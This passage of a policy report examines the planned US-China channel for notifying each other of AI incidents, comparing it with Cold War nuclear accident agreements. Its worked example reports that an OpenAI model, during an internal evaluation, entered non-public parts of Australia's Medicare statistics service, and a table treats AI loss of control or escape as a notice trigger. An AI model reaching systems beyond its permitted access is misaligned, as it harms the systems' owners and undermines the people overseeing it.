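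The two-month extension was the shortest so far. The original suspension of tariffs and its first renewal had each lasted 90 days, and the Kuala Lumpur arrangement a year. But the new deadline fell after the two further meetings that Trump and Xi planned for 2026, at the APEC summit in November and the G20 summit near Miami in December. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) quotes Bessent saying the extension gave both sides "more time" on economic issues. MOFCOM welcomed it on 28 September, saying it created space for further talks, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

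Bessent said on Wednesday that, under the existing deal, China was meeting its target of buying 25 million tonnes of soybeans but was behind on its pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. US officials also said that rare-earth deliveries were falling short.

The White House wrote that the two countries "continue to work" on American concerns about rare earths, with the goal that shipments return to "appropriate levels". It did not define those levels or give a deadline. The wording is weaker than in May, when the White House wrote that China would address these concerns, which put the responsibility on Beijing alone. China's eight points do not mention rare earths.

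The other large item was coal, with China planning to import at least 10 million tonnes from the United States in both 2027 and 2028, according to the fact sheet. China also left this off its eight-point list, though The Straits Times included coal in its report on MOFCOM's 28 September announcement.

China's list also contains nothing on chip controls, which Beijing had reportedly hoped to reopen at the summit. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the difficult questions the leaders left unresolved. China therefore accepted the AI channel without any published American concession on chips, which is further evidence that the channel was not traded for access to technology.

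### What Trump, Xi and Greer said

In his opening remarks at the White House on Thursday, Xi said that both countries had "the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and should keep its development under human control, ABC News reported. He announced no new rule or institution in that passage.

Trump showed no sign of wanting new regulation. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that he said he would "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. If Mills quoted him correctly, his position was consistent with the agreement, since a government can answer messages about AI incidents without regulating its own companies.

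Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News why the two countries did not go further. Both want to avoid a catastrophe, she said, but they find it hard to take aggressive action together because both also value AI for global competition. A communication channel avoids most of that difficulty because it requires little of either country.

According to Mills, Greer confirmed at the end of the visit that there was an AI dialogue but said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting. This seems to contradict the written texts, and some readers could take it to mean that the leaders had not agreed on the incident channel.

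The remark is poorly sourced. Mills quoted it in Auton AI News, a small website, without saying where or to whom Greer had spoken. The quotation does not appear in the summit reports by the Associated Press, Axios or Yonhap, and no major outlet is known to have carried it. Greer did speak publicly that Friday, but Law360's *US, China Agree To Trade Truce Extension, Greer Says* summarised his comments as about the truce and tariffs.

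Mills's account also differs from the official texts on AI. Mills wrote that the two sides agreed to "discuss" an incident-notification mechanism, whereas both governments wrote that they had agreed to *establish* a communication channel. The article appeared more than five hours after the fact sheet but does not seem to reflect it.

The remark may still be genuine, since Greer would have made it before the White House published the fact sheet late that night. Others had the same impression on Friday, when Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met.

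Bessent had already announced a formal dialogue with an "incident line", so Greer could truthfully have said that the presidents' meeting added nothing specific to it. That is the simplest way to reconcile the remark with the fact sheet and China's list, which then confirmed the plan in writing. Whatever Greer said, those two published texts are much better evidence of what the governments agreed than an untraced quotation.

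### The Foreign Ministry's answers of 28 September

AI was a main subject at the Foreign Ministry's first regular press conference after the summit, on 28 September. Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an important way to develop AI for good and a natural part of building "constructive strategic stability" between the two countries, according to the Chinese outlet 直新闻 in *中美元首会晤后首场蓝厅记者会* (2026).

The first of China's eight points uses the phrase "constructive strategic stability" for the whole US-China relationship. Guo linked the AI dialogue to that goal, which Xi had personally endorsed, and so gave Chinese officials a political reason to keep the talks going. The link could also hurt the talks, because a serious quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs might make it harder for Beijing to continue them while the wider relationship was going badly.

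Guo's reported answers covered the dialogue and China's wider AI governance policy. He did not explain who would run the incident channel or whether China considered itself bound to report incidents through it.

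## Turning the agreement into a working channel, October to 6 December 2026

The two governments named the incident channel at the summit but published no rules for it. In the weeks that followed, commentators in both countries suggested what the governments should settle at the next session of the AI dialogue, due in November.

### Proposals for the November session

Around the start of October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What China and the US will discuss in November's AI dialogue"). Foreign analysts watch the account for hints of official thinking. A person connected with the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short, so the two countries planned to deal with specifics in November. That would help explain why the summit texts contain so little detail.

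According to the account, the two governments should first agree on categories and grades of AI risk, including which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what would follow if a government failed to report. It also called for AI to be discussed as part of the wider relationship, with China participating fully and more countries having a say.

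Neither government has published anything as strict as the idea that failing to report should have consequences. Yuyuan Tantian wrote in a commentary that the arrangement could not remain a verbal promise. It used the word 通报 (*tongbao*, to inform officially), which Caixin had used for Bessent's proposal but which does not appear in China's summit text. The commentary is not government policy, but it is slight evidence against the theory that Beijing was the side that wanted looser wording in September.

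Its argument for notices also applied outside emergencies. If governments do not report incidents, they build up no record of cases and cannot see how the risks are changing. This is a reason to report small incidents as well as frightening ones.

American specialists discussed the same subject at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on 6 October. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported the discussion three days later. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who studies China, suggested "selective sharing". The two sides would start by sharing limited information about incidents that worried them, some of it already public, and negotiate detailed rules on what each must disclose later on. He called this a "piecemeal solution" that they could extend over time.

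Chan and the Chinese account Yuyuan Tantian therefore disagreed about what the two sides should do first. Yuyuan Tantian said they could not cooperate later unless they agreed on what a major risk was. Chan thought they could exchange information first and develop the rules from that.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, named two worthwhile results for November: a regular, structured dialogue and some way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that might cross borders. Chan considered both feasible. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control talks need. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines.

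### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the channel on 10 November, at the New York gala of the National Committee on US–China Relations. The committee is a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries. The Treasury released his prepared remarks that day. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he described a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

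That description is closer to his proposal of 20 September than to the summit text. It restores the idea of a warning and some urgency, and the word "serious" sets a threshold of sorts, but it still omits the reference to national security. As Newsroom America reported the remarks, each country would be *able* to send an alert, which is less than a duty to send one.

The phrase about each country's own models raises a new difficulty with open-weight models. If a criminal in Texas ran a Chinese open-weight model and used it to attack a hospital, Beijing would presumably be responsible for sending the alert because the model is Chinese, but only American investigators would know about the attack.

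Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list those subjects. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent warning that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries.

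Xinhua's report on the dinner, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), covered the AI dialogue but not the channel. The omission means little, because the report was short and China had already accepted the channel in writing.

Much of the speech concerned trade. *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Greer had asked He Lifeng for "concrete actions" on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals in a video call the week before. China complained on the call about American trade restrictions. Both sides had made much the same complaints in July.

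### AI at the Shenzhen meetings

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Their meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Xinhua's Chinese readout has one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI security risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. The sentence uses the ordinary word for AI. Xinhua's summary of Trump's remarks uses his term, "super intelligence" (超级智能), and lists it after farm goods and energy as an area for more cooperation.

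The readout does not mention the incident channel or the AI dialogue, but it records an agreement to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports the same plan in English. Officials could put the channel's rules into that plan, though neither government has announced that they will. He Lifeng attended the meeting.

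At the APEC leaders' meeting the same day, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) drew the same contrast. Trump's objection does not rule out the channel, which does not regulate anyone, but it makes a version with many member countries unlikely while he is in office.

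A day later, Bessent made the most substantial claim about AI, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

If Bessent was right, this goes well beyond the understanding that Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But his wording varied. At one point he spoke of "any military decisions" and at others of "major" actions or operations. A cyberattack might count under the first description but not the second. Xinhua reported Xi's remark about human control as his own view, not as a joint agreement, and did not mention the military. The two accounts are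 compatible, but only Bessent's includes a commitment on military AI.

Such a commitment could make some notices harder to send. If a military AI system launched an attack by itself, a government that had promised to keep humans in charge would have to admit breaking that promise in order to warn its rival. It might stay silent instead, even though a warning could matter most in that case.

### The dialogue, the channel and the truce on 6 December

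There is no known public record that the AI dialogue met in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes wrote that the governments had announced no separate date for it. On 24 November, Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in which the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next session as scheduled for that month and did not say that it had taken place.

Officials may have met without telling the press. The two governments may also count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and Yonhap had interpreted the September wording that way in a report in The Korea Times. Neither possibility would be very encouraging for the channel. The presidents had little time to discuss reporting deadlines in an hour that also had to cover Taiwan, trade and drugs, and if their officials settled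 such matters privately, they have published nothing about it.

There is also no known announcement that the channel has opened, that either government has chosen an office to run it, or that anyone has used it. Based on public evidence, it was still a plan on 6 December.

The tariff truce was in force until 10 January 2027. Ng, citing China's Commerce Ministry, reported that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that its agricultural working group was due to meet soon. The tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction were unfinished. Trump and Xi were to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and AsiaOne reported that the cuts and the future of the truce appeared to depend on that meeting.

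On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced that Chinese companies could buy under licence. The same day, a reporter asked Mao Ning, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. She objected to "closed and exclusive" groups, according to China News Service.

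### What a notification system must specify

A working notification system needs a trigger, a deadline, a contact point, agreed contents for each notice, some means of verification and a rule about the response. Governments have worked out such terms before for nuclear dangers, and three of their agreements are especially useful for comparison.

The first is the US–Soviet agreement of September 1971 on nuclear accidents, which Bessent's original proposal resembled.

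The second came out of the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The United States and China are both parties, so each has already accepted a duty to warn the other about one kind of technological accident.

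The third agreement, signed in September 1987, created a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Washington and another in Moscow. Their main job at first was to exchange notices of missile launches.

| Question | US–Soviet agreement, 1971 | Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | Risk reduction centres, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon; unidentified objects on missile warning systems; signs of interference with those systems. In each case there must be a risk of nuclear war | A radioactive release that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety | Ballistic missile launches that earlier agreements already covered; other messages are voluntary |
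| Deadline | "Immediately" | "Forthwith" for the first notice, "promptly" for further information | Before the launch; a 1988 agreement set at least 24 hours for long-range missiles |
| Contact point | The hotline for urgent messages | Named authorities and contact points, available at all times; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also receives and passes on notices | A national centre in each capital, with dedicated links |
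| Content | Not specified for accidents | Time, place and nature of the accident, the facility, the known or assumed cause, details of the release, weather and protective measures | Agreed formats; for long-range missiles, the planned date, launch area and impact area |
| Verification | None, but either side may ask for information | None | None in the agreement itself |
| Response | The weapon's owner must try to make it harmless or destroy it | The notifying state must answer requests for more information as far as is reasonably practicable | No general duty to reply; the centres' representatives meet at least once a year |

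Neither of the two accident agreements contains a numerical threshold. The 1986 convention applies when a release of radiation could cross a border and be significant for another country, but it does not define how much radiation is significant. A similar test for AI would cover any incident that has affected, or may affect, computer systems in the other country. Officials could apply that test without first agreeing on a scale of AI risks.

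The order of events in nuclear safety also supports Chan over Yuyuan Tantian. The IAEA and another agency introduced the international scale for grading nuclear events in 1990, four years after the convention. However, governments already had shared units for measuring radiation in 1986, and nothing comparable exists for the loss of control over an AI system. The grades that Yuyuan Tantian wants would be useful, but the two governments do not need to wait for them.

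A duty to notify "immediately" is of little use if the government does not know about the accident. The 1986 convention makes a state responsible for giving notice of accidents involving companies under its jurisdiction, so it depends on national laws that make those companies report. An American nuclear plant that declares an emergency must tell the federal regulator within an hour. The nearest American rule for advanced AI, a law California passed in 2025, allows much more time. It gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move before the federal government on cooperation with China, but a report to the state cannot help the Chinese government until someone in the federal government hears of it.

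The nuclear comparison is weakest on verification. Fallout drifts into other countries, where anyone with a detector can measure it, so a state that hides a large accident will probably be found out. Evidence of an AI incident is usually in computer logs, which belong to the developer and the victim. The two governments could partly make up for this by including technical traces of the incident in each notice, so that the recipient could search its own networks for the same activity.

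The 1987 centres are probably the best model for the contact point. Each had its own staff, and they regularly exchanged messages about missile tests. A channel kept only for AI disasters might go unused for years, and the officials on duty when a message arrived might never have handled one. Exchanging the minor cases that Yuyuan Tantian wants on record, or the public information that Chan would start with, would give officials practice.

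### A worked illustration: the Medicare statistics case

The incident in the following example took place in June 2026, three months before the two governments agreed on a channel, so the United States had no obligation to tell China about it.

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to EconoTimes' summary of the company's statement. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients or clients.

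Whether Washington would have owed Beijing a notice depends first on the trigger. The table applies six versions to the facts in OpenAI's statement.

| Trigger | Notice to Beijing due? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An incident that "could affect" national security (the Associated Press wording of the September proposal) | Arguable | Health statistics are not a security matter, but a model that can enter a government system might be |
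| An incident serious enough to be a national security event (the stricter wording in other reports) | No | OpenAI found no sign of access to individual records, and the statement mentions no other damage |
| The summit text | No | It contains no duty to notify |
| A serious incident involving a country's own models (Bessent in November) | Arguable | The model was American, but the known harm was small |
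| Effects across a border, on the pattern of the 1986 convention | No | The affected country was Australia |
| Loss of control or escape (Yuyuan Tantian's example) | Probably | The model entered restricted parts of an outside system during an internal exercise |

The model entered a foreign government's system, but under the border test that alone would not have required the United States to notify China. A convention on the 1986 pattern requires a warning to the countries that an accident has affected or may affect. Under such a rule, the United States would have had to tell Australia, but China only if the model might also have reached Chinese systems.

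If the two governments had adopted one of the wider triggers and a notice was due, the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI discovered the intrusion and told the US government. If the company had taken a month to do both, China would have received the notice a month after the intrusion, even if the US government had sent it within an hour of being told. California's law would probably not have helped, because its definition of a critical incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

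Neither government has named an office to receive notices, so an American official who wanted to send the notice in June would probably have had to go through Bessent and He Lifeng or through an embassy. Under the 1987 model, a duty officer would have filled in a form and sent it to a counterpart in Beijing.

A short first notice could have given the date, described an American model's unintended entry into a government statistics service in a third country during testing, and added that there was no evidence of access to personal records. It would not have needed to name the model or explain how it got in. Washington would also have had to ask Australia, a close ally, before telling China about a weakness in an Australian government system. Neither Bessent's proposal nor the summit texts have a published rule for incidents in third countries, although American and Chinese models are used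 worldwide.

Beijing could not have checked the notice, because OpenAI and the Australian government held the evidence. A report of "no evidence" of access to patient records is also weaker than a finding that the model did not access any. China might reasonably have asked whether the same model had entered Chinese systems during the exercise. That question would have been the most useful part of the exchange for China, but the answer could only have come from OpenAI's records. A rule like the one in the 1986 convention would have required the United States to reply as far as it reasonably could.

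Most of these triggers would therefore not clearly have required a notice, and the Americans could have justified not sending one. But it would have been a good case to report voluntarily. OpenAI reported no harm to individuals and later described the incident in public, so a short message would have had little downside for Washington and would have given both governments practice.

### Objections to the channel

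Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident calls for a notice and no common understanding of how to respond to one, so a technical fault could look like an attack. He used the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example. EconoTimes summarised his argument.

The nuclear agreements answer the first half of this objection fairly well, because governments have worked with loose triggers for decades. The 1971 agreement also partly addresses misreading by allowing either side to ask for information about an unexplained nuclear incident, so a government can check before it retaliates. LaRoche's point about the response is harder to answer. A Chinese official who learns from Washington that American AI agents have accidentally entered a power company's network has to decide whether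 the message is honest or cover for an American operation. Better definitions would not settle that doubt, but a record of accurate earlier notices would help.

Chan warns that distrust between the governments could hold back even limited cooperation, and events in November supported his warning. By 24 November the United States had put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies, one of them linked to China's Alibaba, on its export blacklist, according to a Caixin headline. Chinese officials could easily conclude that Washington wants information about China's AI accidents while trying to slow China's AI industry.

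The two governments that signed the 1971 agreement did so during the Vietnam War, despite their hostility and distrust. Each had nuclear weapons aimed at the other and feared that a mistake could destroy it, so each wanted the warnings even without trusting the other's intentions. Washington and Beijing have a weaker motive, because AI incidents have so far caused much less harm than a nuclear war would. This makes Chan's modest first steps sensible. A government risks little by sharing facts that are already public, and it can stop if the other side shares nothing in return.

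The third objection is that a detailed notice could reveal secrets to a rival, such as what an unreleased model can do, where the developer's controls failed or which of the reporting country's networks are weak. Governments would be especially reluctant to report an incident that involved a military or intelligence system, and companies would worry about trade secrets.

A two-stage notice would reduce this problem. The first message would contain only the facts that the other government needs to avoid a dangerous misunderstanding, and technical details would follow if they helped it to protect itself. The 1986 convention also uses a brief first notice followed by more information, and it lets a state provide information in confidence. But a very brief notice may be useless for defence. If an American model had exploited a flaw in software that Chinese hospitals also use, the message would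 have to name the software to help protect those hospitals, but naming it would also help China's hackers. The two governments would have to decide such cases one at a time.

The most practical reason for doubt is that China has several times failed to answer American calls during crises. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan island, US ambassador Joseph Prueher spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who did not take his calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China's Defence Ministry later said that the American action had not created a suitable atmosphere for a conversation. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, complained in 2021 that the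 existing hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room when Washington used them.

These cases concerned military encounters in which each government blamed the other, and refusing to talk was a form of protest. The trade channel has stayed open through repeated disputes, but nobody has tested it in a security crisis. China also suspended several military contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and it could suspend the AI channel for similar reasons.

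Written notices are less exposed to this problem than telephone calls, because a warning that an AI system is out of control can help the recipient even if nobody acknowledges it, as long as someone reads it. But a question needs a reply, and if Washington asked whether an attack from Chinese servers was deliberate and Beijing stayed silent, American officials might take the silence as a confession. The two governments could lower that risk by requiring the receiving office to confirm every message within a fixed time, even if it has no answer yet, and by sending regular test messages to check that someone is there.

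Even a perfectly staffed channel would be used only after something had gone wrong. Abiri therefore called it a good first step and argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models before release is a move toward that, but Abiri wanted obligations on developers, which Trump had spent the autumn rejecting.
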